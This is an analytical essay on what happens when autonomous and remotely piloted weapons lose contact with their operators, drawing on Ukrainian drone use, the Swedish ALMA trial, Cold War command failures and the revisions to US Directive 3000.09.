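Ukrainian forces now use terminal guidance widely, mostly in a supporting role. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. Defense One (2026) describes growing use of such guidance packages, such as the TFL-1 module. KSE Institute's March survey, *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), lists terminal guidance among the products that keep drones effective under jamming, but notes that military AI in Ukraine still mostly has a human in the loop.

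Irina Terekh, the head of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company's software compares the camera image with a map to make a final correction. She said it can also recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication. She thinks a human should make the final decision, but on a long flight that decision may come hours before impact.

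On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, sent drones from hidden trucks to attack bombers at Russian air bases. The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, AI software flew them along a planned route to their targets. There is no independent count of how many did so. Parked bombers suit this method because they are large, easy to recognise and unlikely to move, so it matters less if the operator's information is out of date.

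Most evidence on success rates is old. Qubit puts the hit rate of Ukrainian FPV drones at about 40–60% under good conditions in 2023, and at less than 20–30% in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. Those figures date from before terminal guidance was common, and both sides have since changed their jammers, radios and drones.

In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, wrote that equipping drones with AI could often cut the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two (Breaking Defense, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, 2025). If every target needed exactly one hit, the hit rate would have risen from about 12% to at least 50%. But some targets need several hits, and "often" doesn't specify how frequently the software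 failed. There seems to be no comparable public figure for 2026.

Bondar has been much more reserved about full autonomy. After her 2025 report, she wanted people to know that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Defense Daily reported that she also told a webinar that technology to let drones operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. This is consistent with her claim about terminal guidance, since software may be good at following a marked truck for 12 seconds but unreliable at finding the right truck after an hour alone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines Russia's work on such autonomy.

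The experts UNN interviewed disagree about how advanced automated target selection already is. One expert sees it in practically every Ukrainian video of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes a simpler system, in which a computer compares the camera image with stored examples and steers towards a match without understanding the situation. Viewers can't tell from the videos who is right, because the last seconds of a strike look much the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

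Another of UNN's experts warns that if a drone has to fly 200 km on its own, an error on the way could make it a danger to friendly forces or civilians. He would have the operator guide it to the target area first and let it search only there.

### The Swedish ALMA trial

A trial in Sweden went beyond terminal guidance. ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) is a low-cost loitering weapon project led by the weapons manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. Its recognition software comes from Scaleout Systems, a startup founded by Uppsala University researchers. The companies first showed ALMA publicly in January 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*.

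The primary source on the ALMA demonstration at BAE Systems Bofors' Winter Demo 2026 is *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, from the developer, Scaleout. It states that the onboard software distinguished several types of target during a search flight and chose between them according to the mission's needs, without a continuous radio link.

Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the drone's mission, based partly on Scaleout's video. After someone pressed a button to start the system, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set its parameters, and a pilot stood by to take over if something went wrong. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own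 target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human.

The software therefore chose an individual vehicle, but people had decided beforehand which kinds of vehicle counted as targets and which mattered most. Under the US definitions, a weapon used this way would be autonomous, and it would also be operator-supervised as long as the pilot could stop it in time. The mission didn't need communication, but because a pilot was standing by, it doesn't show what the drone would have done if something had gone wrong and nobody could intervene.

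One successful flight is also little evidence of reliability. Measuring reliability would take many flights past civilian vehicles, burnt-out wrecks and decoys, with the mistakes counted. Tom's Hardware notes that the weapon has not been used in combat and that NATO has not ordered it.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives more detail about what seems to be a separate winter test, at Karlskoga. The paper doesn't mention ALMA, and the targets were a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software scores each detected object, and the drone pursues whichever has the highest score at that moment, so it can switch to a more valuable target during the flight without human approval.

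To find out how far away an object is, the software uses

*Z* = *fW* / *w*

where *Z* is the distance, *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *W* is the object's real width and *w* is its width in the picture in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a launcher 7 m wide from the side that appears 35 pixels wide is 200 m away. The formula works only if the software has recognised the object correctly. If it is really a van 5 m long, it is only about 143 m away. A mistake about what something is therefore becomes a mistake about where it is, at least until the drone gets closer and measures again. In Scaleout's tests, single estimates were off by 0.5–5%, and combining many of them brought the error down to 1–2 m.

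If the target disappears, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking. It attacks again once it detects the target with enough confidence. Scaleout doesn't describe any check that the vehicle the drone finds there is the same one, which matters more on a road with traffic than in an empty snowfield.

A drone can store its detections while the radio is down and send them when contact returns. In June 2026, Scaleout tested this kind of storage with two ground computers for the Swedish Air Force. According to Tom's Hardware, engineers cut one computer off completely, and it kept detecting objects at full speed. After reconnecting, it sent a heartbeat signal first, then critical alerts, then routine data. Such a record could show an operator what a drone had detected during an hour without contact, but it would arrive too late to stop an attack made in that time. A weapon that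 destroys itself on impact may also destroy the record.

### Limits on area, time and target

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. People lose the ability to correct it when the link fails. The less planners can correct a weapon after launch, the more tightly they have to limit its freedom beforehand.

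Artillery has used such limits for years. BONUS is a 155 mm shell that releases two smaller munitions over the target area. Each independently looks for a vehicle and attacks it (BAE Systems, *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*), and nobody can stop them after the gun fires. But each can search only about 32,000 square metres (Shephard Media, *US Army to procure BONUS precision-guided munitions*), a circle with a radius of about 100 m. They search as they fall, so the gunners need to know what will be in one small area a minute or so after firing.

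A drone that searches a strip 200 metres wide at 20 metres per second covers 800,000 square metres in 200 seconds, 25 times as much as one BONUS munition. In an hour it covers 450 times as much as the munition, and the planners' information about who is in the area becomes more outdated as the search goes on.

Software can keep a drone inside a set boundary. A British project, CURBER, demonstrated this for the Royal Air Force, and its software is meant to contain the drone even after a technical malfunction, according to Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF*. But containment depends on accurate navigation. If spoofing makes a drone place itself 2 km west of its true position, the area it is confined to shifts 2 km east, and the software will still register the drone as inside the original boundary.

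A time limit reduces the harm from every kind of failure. In Scharre's analysis, the damage a system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it takes a person to correct it. If nobody can correct it, the weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A timer that ends the search after ten minutes limits the damage, provided it doesn't depend on the software that failed. Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when the time is up. A loitering weapon that destroys itself over an empty field is safer than one that lands intact with a live warhead.

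The limit on target type is the hardest to check. Airbus (2026) gives the example of an order to find all surface-to-air missile systems in a defined area. This category is clear to people, but the software can only compare what its camera shows with images of such systems, and it might rate a crane truck in fog as a close match. Narrow categories help, especially if no civilian vehicle looks similar.

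The target category also can't change after launch. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, explained in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a disconnected unit keeps using its last approved model and stores its detections. If analysts discover that the model mistakes a type of ambulance for a command vehicle, they can correct it on every connected drone but not on those out of contact.

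### How small errors add up

The three limits together determine how many harmless objects a weapon will inspect. Take an invented example in which the 800,000 square metres above contain 50 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The drone will come across 40 of them. Suppose its software wrongly accepts each one as a target with a probability of 0.5%, which would be a good result for a difficult recognition task. The chance that it accepts at least one is

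1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

If a connected operator looks at every proposed target and rejects nine errors in ten, the error rate per vehicle falls to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one false target falls to

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰ ≈ 2%

So an error rate that sounds small leads to a false target on almost one flight in five if nobody checks. Halving the search time cuts the number of vehicles the drone meets to 20 and the chance of a false target to about 9.5%. If a force sends 20 drones on full-length searches of similar areas, the chance of at least one false target is about 98%.

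The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably not quite true. If the 40 vehicles are identical buses, and the software is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, the chance of at least one false target drops to 0.5%, but any such error produces 40 false targets. The average stays at 0.2 false targets per flight. Drones running the same software also share the same blind spots, and Scharre warns that this could make many weapons fail at once.

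The operator's 90% rejection rate for errors is also only an assumption. An operator who trusts the software, as the Patriot crews did, may reject far fewer. Fog that caused the software's mistake would also obscure the operator's view.

### Idle machines and unsupervised attacks

In the well-documented cases, losing the link has mostly left machines idle or destroyed them. The Navy's boats drifted off California, and Ukraine's drones fell or drifted when Starshield stopped working at speed. Qubit cites a 2023 estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, mainly to jamming. The estimate is too old to describe the current war, but even a small fraction of those losses would far outnumber the known unsupervised attacks.

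Armed aircraft have also flown off course without attacking anyone. On 13 September 2009, a US crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and the drone flew towards the Tajik border. A US fighter jet shot at it to stop it leaving the country. Because a Reaper doesn't choose targets, the danger was that it would crash or violate the border.

The closest thing to a known counterexample comes from Libya, where forces used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops in 2020, according to a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". It didn't establish that a drone had selected and hit someone by itself, and the manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack. By the SBU's own account, its drones did attack after losing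 their signal, but people had chosen the bombers as targets.

This record is reassuring about remotely piloted machines, which can't do much without their pilots. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because hardly any of the lost machines could have selected a target. Crashes are also probably reported more often than mistaken strikes. A drone that crashes in a field leaves a wreck that anyone can photograph, but if a drone hits the wrong truck after its link fails, its operator may never find out, and survivors can't tell whether a pilot was in control.

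If *n* autonomous weapons lose contact and none attacks a wrong target, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 flights out of contact without an error, and the public record contains far fewer.

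## Gaps in command when forces are out of contact

A drone's operator is near the bottom of a chain of command. Orders come down from a government through several headquarters, and reports go back up. When a weapon loses its link, everyone above the operator loses some control as well. They can't change or withdraw an order, learn its results, keep their units out of each other's way, or tell an adversary with any confidence what their own forces are doing.

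The best records of these gaps come from crewed ships, bombers and headquarters in the 1960s. The people involved could sometimes correct a mistake that a machine would have repeated, so these cases are better evidence of how contact fails than of how autonomous weapons would behave afterwards.

### Orders that cannot be changed or withdrawn

Commanders may want to withdraw an order because the plan has changed or because the law requires them to cancel an attack. The new order is useful only if headquarters sends it early enough to be relayed and carried out before the event it is meant to prevent.

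On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked USS Liberty, an American signals intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel said its forces had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, but many survivors don't accept this. According to the US National Security Agency's 1981 history of the attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had sent an order almost 11 hours earlier to keep the Liberty at least 100 nautical miles (185 km) from the coast. The order had to pass through headquarters in Europe, and the Sixth Fleet didn't send its own instruction to the ship until less than three hours before the attack. Communications staff also sent a copy of one message to the Philippines by mistake. None of the messages reached the Liberty in time.

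At its top speed of about 18 knots, the Liberty would have needed more than four hours to get 100 nautical miles out. The Sixth Fleet's message was therefore sent too late for the ship to comply fully, although it could still have moved almost 50 nautical miles if the message had arrived promptly. The ship's radios were working that morning, but relays between headquarters used up most of the 11 hours. A good link to the last unit in a chain doesn't guarantee that an order will reach it.

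Nobody can recall or retarget US and Russian nuclear missiles in flight, and they carry no self-destruct mechanism, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Control can also fail before launch. In October 2010, a launch control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles for nearly an hour because someone had improperly installed a computer's circuit card during maintenance. Most of the discussion was about whether the United States could still have fired the missiles, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, was more worried that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch.

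### Silence in place of a report

A commander who doesn't know the result of an attack may order it again. If one weapon destroys its target 70% of the time, two give a 91% chance of success and three give about 97%. A commander who wants at least a 95% chance therefore has to send three if no reports come back. With a report after each attack, the commander can send the next weapon only if the previous one missed, and will use 1 + 0.3 + 0.09, or about 1.4, on average. The lack of reports roughly doubles the number of weapons used, and the extra ones may arrive after medics have reached the target.

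Headquarters also has to work out why a unit has stopped reporting. US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, faced this question in November 1961, when SAC and Soviet forces were both tense over Berlin. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), an article in The Washington Star, describes what happened at SAC's underground headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska. At five in the morning, lights on a signal board indicated that something had gone wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), whose giant radars in Greenland and Alaska scanned for Soviet missiles. Officers tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

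An attacker would have good reason to destroy the radars first, and missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. But there was no intelligence of Soviet preparations. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off. Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes. As a precaution, Power let the bombers keep taxiing, and twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of SAC's bombers were ready to take off.

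Accounts of the alert differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists, citing a 2013 book by Eric Schlosser, dates it to 24 November and mentions only the radar at Thule in Greenland. It says the alarm ended when a bomber circling over Thule made contact with the station. The bomber's message could have arrived at about the time the lines came back, so both accounts of how the alarm ended may be true.

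The Air Force had tried to prevent this failure. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, data from Thule could travel by undersea cable to Newfoundland or by a chain of radio stations through Baffin Island, and the Alaskan site also had two routes. But all of these routes ended at Colorado Springs, which passed the data on to SAC in Omaha. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, records that Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send missile data straight from the radar sites to SAC. Fryklund reported that the backup lines ran together at one point, and the Union of Concerned Scientists blames the failure on a single AT&T switch in Colorado.

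SAC's officers thought two failures at once were very unlikely, which was reasonable if the lines were independent. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack in a given hour is one in a million, and an attack would cut both connections half the time. If each connection fails by accident in one hour in 10,000 and the causes are unrelated, both fail together in one hour in 100 million. The probability that a double silence means an attack is then

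(0.5 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 98%

If both connections run through one switch that fails in one hour in 100,000, the 10⁻⁸ becomes 10⁻⁵ and the probability drops to about 5%. The officers in Omaha heard the same silence either way, and could tell which calculation applied only if they knew how the telephone company had routed its lines.

A headquarters that directs drones can use the same reasoning. If 20 drones go silent in the same second, a broken relay is more likely than 20 simultaneous shootdowns. If they drop out one by one along a road, someone is probably shooting them down.

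### Units that cannot avoid one another

Commanders keep their own units apart by assigning them separate areas, heights or times, and adjust the plan by radio. If the radio fails, they cannot adjust it, and small delays can make the plan dangerous to follow.

Suppose a drone has to fly 100 km home at 120 km/h, which should take 50 minutes, and a friendly air-defence battery agrees to hold its fire for ten minutes around the expected arrival. With a 30 km/h headwind, the flight would take about 67 minutes, and the drone would arrive well after the battery had gone back to treating unknown aircraft as hostile. If the control link were working, the drone's operator could ask for more time. In 2003, a Patriot battery that lacked a direct link to its own headquarters shot down a British Tornado that was also returning home.

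Weapons that can't communicate with each other also duplicate attacks. If ten drones each choose at random among ten trucks, they will hit on average

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

different trucks, and the other three or four drones will attack trucks that another drone has already chosen. Software that always pursues the highest-scoring vehicle, like the software in the Swedish test at Karlskoga, could do worse and send all ten to the same truck. Planners can avoid this by giving each drone its own stretch of road before launch, but a drone whose stretch turns out to be empty then can't help its neighbour.

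### Nothing reliable to tell an adversary

In a crisis, rival leaders try to reassure each other about what their forces are doing. A leader who has lost contact with a unit can only say what its last orders were, and the other side may not believe this.

Even a correct message can fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the notice didn't reach the right Russian personnel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin retrieved his launch codes. Satellites then showed no sign of further launches.

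In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union had four diesel-electric submarines near Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The submarines had to come close to the surface to receive Moscow's broadcasts, which they could hardly do while American destroyers were hunting them. On 27 October, US ships dropped small signalling charges around one of them, B-59, to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this procedure a few days earlier, but Soviet submariners later said they had never received it. The crew had no good way to tell a signal from an attack, or to find out whether war had started. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute at George Washington University, also describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns aboard the submarines.

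During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Nikita Khrushchev could not have assured President Kennedy that the Soviet submarine B-59 would hold its fire, because he could neither ask its captain nor give him an order. The US Navy, meanwhile, did not know that another Soviet submarine, which it forced to the surface on 31 October, carried a nuclear torpedo, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002).

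Accounts differ on how close B-59 came to firing. The best-known comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board. He recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was submerged, and that Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank, helped to calm him. In a 1997 talk, later published in translation as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov instead emphasized the danger after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the tower with searchlights and fired nearby, and a captain could have taken this for an attack and dived to fight back. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* reports that a commander, blinded and disoriented, panicked and came close to launching.

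Arkhipov rejected the story based on Orlov's recollections and, according to the National Security Archive, saw it as part of a plot to "denigrate and defame prominent Soviet military and naval leaders". Both men were on board, but Orlov spoke decades later and Arkhipov clearly wanted to protect the navy's reputation. The evidence is stronger for a serious risk of misunderstanding than for a spoken order to prepare the torpedo. In either version, the captain had to decide with almost no outside information.

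### Instructions written for silence

Commanders write instructions in advance for what forces should do if contact fails. SAC's bombers had one of the simplest. Fryklund writes that if General Power had ordered them to take off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed. SAC called this positive control. It allowed bombers to launch on an ambiguous warning without committing anyone to war. Wainstein and colleagues point out that this option did not exist for missiles.

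Under mission command, a commander states the aim and the limits and leaves the means to subordinates. The practice goes back to the 19th-century Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general approach to command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) describes mission command's central document, the commander's intent, as a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Subordinates who lose contact can then act on the purpose when the original plan no longer fits. They have a duty to show "disciplined initiative", and the commander has to trust them and accept the risk that they will make mistakes.

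Britain's letters of last resort contain instructions for nuclear submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed. Each new prime minister writes one to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. The commander opens it only if checks suggest that Britain has suffered a devastating attack and no legitimate authority is left. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The letters are secret, and officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and joining an ally's forces.

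The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s for the same purpose. According to accounts by former Soviet officers, which outsiders can't fully verify, leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and links to the General Staff were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a protected bunker. They could launch rockets to fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, but contrary to its popular image, Perimeter seems to have been unable to start a nuclear war by itself.

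| Instruction | What sets it off | What happens next | The cost if the silence is only a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control of bombers | No further order to proceed | The crew turns back | An attack that leaders wanted doesn't happen |
| Mission command | The plan no longer fits and no new order arrives | The subordinate pursues the stated aim by other means | The subordinate may pursue an aim the commander has dropped |
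| Letters of last resort | Lost contact and other signs that the government is gone | The submarine commander follows the letter | A submarine could act for a government that still exists |
| Perimeter | Prior activation, detected explosions and dead links | Duty officers can order a launch | A few officers may have to judge false readings |

The last two could lead to nuclear war if people misread the silence, and both require evidence beyond silence. SAC in 1961 had a dead line and a warning light. Perimeter's officers would also have had readings from sensors that don't depend on the telephone network. A BBC broadcast is a cruder check, but it is useful because a fault in the navy's radio system wouldn't take Radio 4 off the air.

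### What a person can infer from the aim

Some officers want to extend mission command to machines. In *Letting Go of the Loop*, a student paper at the US Naval War College, Air Force major Heins (2018) argues that commanders should adapt it to weapons that nobody can control for at least part of the mission after launch. Heins believes this would change how commanders exercise control, not remove it, and recommends starting with defensive weapons. The strongest point in favour of the idea is that human subordinates have always acted out of their commander's sight.

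A human subordinate understands why an order exists. Suppose a commander orders a platoon to destroy trucks on a road so that the enemy can't reinforce a town before dawn. The platoon loses contact and then sees trucks driving away from the town, full of wounded soldiers and families. The order doesn't cover this case, but a sensible lieutenant will still work out that stopping the trucks does nothing for its purpose and would probably be a crime. A drone that has only a description of enemy trucks will identify them as targets.

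Engineers could program a drone to attack only trucks heading towards a contested town, and only before dawn. Such rules turn part of the commander's aim into conditions that software can check, but they work only for the cases somebody thought of. If the enemy gives up the town at midnight and then sends trucks back to collect the dead, those trucks still meet both conditions, and the drone would attack them unless it could detect that the battle was over. Software that interprets written instructions may handle more of these cases, but the commander then has to trust an interpretation that nobody can check while the link is down.

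Scharre argues that people, unlike machines, can depart from their instructions when common sense requires it. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983 an early-warning satellite reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. The system appeared to be working, so procedure required Petrov to report an attack. He instead told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he didn't believe the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that a different officer might have acted differently, so this was hardly a dependable safeguard.

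People can also infer too little and apply their orders about as rigidly as any machine could. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant ordered to hold out on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting for 29 years after the Second World War ended. He dismissed leaflets and newspapers about the surrender as enemy tricks, and he and his companions killed a number of islanders. He stopped in 1974, when his former commander came and read him an order to do so.

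Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and find that whether machines meet several of them depends on the machine's role. They don't claim that machines already meet the standards of mission command, but they think demands for constant human control assume too little machine autonomy and too much micromanagement. However, they list monitoring and assessing progress as one of the four functions of mission command. A broken downlink removes that function, so a commander who relies on mission command because the link may fail loses part of it when the link does fail.

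### A ceasefire that 50 weapons cannot hear

In a hypothetical scenario, two countries agree at 17:30 that a ceasefire will begin at 18:00. At 18:00, one of them has 50 autonomous weapons in the air, searching for military vehicles, with enough fuel to last until 19:00. Jamming has blocked their receivers since 17:00, so the halt order can't reach them. Each minute, each weapon has a 1% chance of finding and attacking something its software accepts as a target.

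The chance that a given weapon attacks during the hour after the ceasefire is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

which means about 23 attacks in all. If the jamming stops at 18:20 and the halt order then reaches every weapon, there will still be about nine.

Even if the order reaches most of the weapons, the chance of an attack can remain high. If it reaches 45 of the 50 at 18:00, and each of the other five has a 45% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one will attack is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. To keep the chance of any attack below 5%, the order would have to reach each weapon with a probability of about 99.8%. This figure assumes that weapons miss the order independently, but a single jammer would more likely block the order to all of them or to none.

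If weapons that are out of contact destroy vehicles after a ceasefire, the other side's leaders can't tell whether the owner has lost control of them or is cheating, because a cheating government would also blame jamming. The owner can make its explanation easier to test by announcing how many weapons are out of contact, where they are searching and when their fuel will run out. An attack after that time would show that the explanation was false or incomplete. The announcement would also help the other side find the weapons and shoot them down, which the owner should want under a ceasefire.

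A human unit that was out of contact might also miss a ceasefire order. But its soldiers would notice that the guns had stopped and that the enemy was walking in the open, and some would hold their fire until they knew more.

If the designers had made the weapons break off after ten minutes without contact, all 50 would have stopped by 17:10 and none would have broken the ceasefire. But the enemy's jammer would then have ended the attack 50 minutes before the ceasefire began. A simpler remedy is to start the ceasefire at 19:00, when the weapons have run out of fuel, although this means another hour of ordinary fighting.

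### Does cutting sensors and links cause escalation?

Many analysts think attacks on sensors and communication links make a larger war more likely. Forces planning a surprise attack have good reason to disable radars and communications first, so the victim may take their loss as the start of such an attack. Commanders who expect to lose contact may also use their weapons early or authorize subordinates in advance to fire. The danger is greatest where the same radar or satellite serves both conventional and nuclear forces, because the attacker may intend to weaken only the conventional forces, and the victim may fear that its nuclear forces are the target.

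Wainstein and colleagues wrote that an enemy could spoof, black out or attack the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, but that the United States could treat such an event as a sign of attack, which would make surprise harder to achieve. That readiness to suspect an attack helps to deter one, but it also makes a broken switch more dangerous because the failure could be mistaken for enemy action.

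Solar storms can disrupt radar and communications as an enemy can. In May 1967, a solar storm degraded Strategic Air Command's (SAC) communications with its aircraft and then the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars, according to CBS News. SAC prepared more aircraft while military space-weather forecasters argued that the cause was natural. The forecasters prevailed, and the additional aircraft stayed on the ground.

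These cases show that a loss of contact can raise the alert level, but not that it leads to war, since all of them ended without an attack. Deliberate attacks on warning radars have also remained limited so far. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, which worried US officials, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Iran's strikes on American and allied radars in 2026 are weaker evidence because Iran had no nuclear weapons. There are too few cases to rule out a small risk of a catastrophic outcome.

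The main reply is that weapons can be designed to stop attacking when they lose contact. A broken link then can't start or prolong a fight by itself, and leaders have less reason to fear what their own units are doing while out of contact. SAC's bombers had this safeguard. The 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming also did nothing when their launch centre lost contact with them, and the United States did not mistake the fault for an attack.

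But stopping by default gives an enemy a reason to jam communications. A commander who expects jamming may then want to attack before it starts, which is one of the pressures the default was meant to remove. For a defensive weapon, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing, because a ship whose guns shut down whenever it lost contact with headquarters would be an easier target for missiles. The case for stopping is therefore much stronger for weapons that search for targets over enemy territory than for those that shoot down incoming missiles.

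A drone's default behavior after losing contact reassures a foreign government only if that government believes the drone will follow it. The government can't inspect the drone's software, which the owner could change overnight, but it can observe what the drones do when it jams them. If they turn for home every time, it has some reason to think that a drone that has lost contact is harmless. It also learns that it can stop an attack by jamming the drones.

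## What law and policy require when the human cannot see

The US military once had a written rule for what a weapon on a drone could do after losing contact with its operator. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It required designers to ensure that, with "degraded or lost communications", these weapons would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, a weapon could finish an attack on a truck its operator had marked, but could not choose another truck to attack.

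A weapon had to meet this rule to go through the ordinary approval process. One that didn't could still proceed if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon therefore never banned drones that choose new targets while out of contact, but it made those three officials responsible for allowing them.

### What the 2023 directive changed

The Department of Defense kept the rule on lost communications in its 2017 administrative revision of the directive but dropped it in the January 2023 rewrite. In the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) writes that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". That is true of its central requirement, that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not of the rule on lost communications.

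| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications | On an unmanned platform, it must not select and attack new targets | No separate rule |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that need no senior review | Those that meet the lost-communications rule | Those with no mode in which they are intended to be autonomous |
| Weapon that can't keep within its limits | It must stop or "seek" operator input; the limit is time | It must stop or "obtain" operator input; the limits are time, area and other constraints |
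| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons behave this way | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defensive weapons that need no senior review | Those that guard crewed platforms and installations and don't select people as targets | Those that guard crewed or uncrewed platforms, or installations with people, and attack only equipment |
| Urgent military need | A waiver can lift the senior review but not the legal review | A waiver can lift the senior review; a separate clause still requires a legal review |

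The definitions keep most of the old rule. Suppose a drone attacks only what its operator selects, but starts searching by itself when the link fails. Under the 2023 text it has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption applies. The 2012 text would have required approval from officials of about the same rank.

The 2023 text gives less protection against behaviour that nobody intended. The old rule specified what the weapon must not do, whatever the reason, while the new exemption depends on which modes the designers intend. A drone that starts choosing targets because of a software fault now comes under the general duty to minimise failures. That duty isn't new, and the 2012 edition already listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. But in the Department of Defense's 2023 glossary,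 minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest level possible.

The 2023 text is stricter about weapons that can't keep within their limits, because it requires them to "obtain" input rather than only "seek" it. A weapon that only had to seek input could arguably have sent a request, received no reply and continued. Under the 2023 text, a weapon without a link has to stop because it can't obtain input.

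Neither edition requires a weapon to stop solely because it loses its link. If a drone is approved to search an area for 30 minutes and loses contact after five, it may continue for the other 25. The weapon also has to detect that it has left its limits, which a spoofed drone may fail to do.

The directive's rules loosened most clearly for supervised weapons. The 2012 text exempted those guarding places and platforms with people on them, where a supervisor could be close by. The 2023 text also exempts weapons guarding an uncrewed boat, where the supervisor may depend entirely on a radio or satellite link. But an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let operators end an attack even after a system failure, and the glossary lists jamming as a cause of failure. A gun that keeps firing after jamming has cut off its supervisor would therefore not meet the definition, so the boat's designers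 would have to make the gun stop firing or give it a second link. This is an inference from the two definitions, and the directive does not state it explicitly.

### An ordered update and a draft law

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending when Tan wrote about it in late July, too early to establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Any new edition would replace the 2023 clauses.

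The memorandum sets two goals for military AI that conflict when a link fails. The AI must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor the system and its outcomes and take corrective action, which for a drone requires both a downlink and an uplink. It must also be "robust", which includes performing well outside its intended operating conditions. A drone that keeps searching after jamming may be robust in this sense, but nobody can control it.

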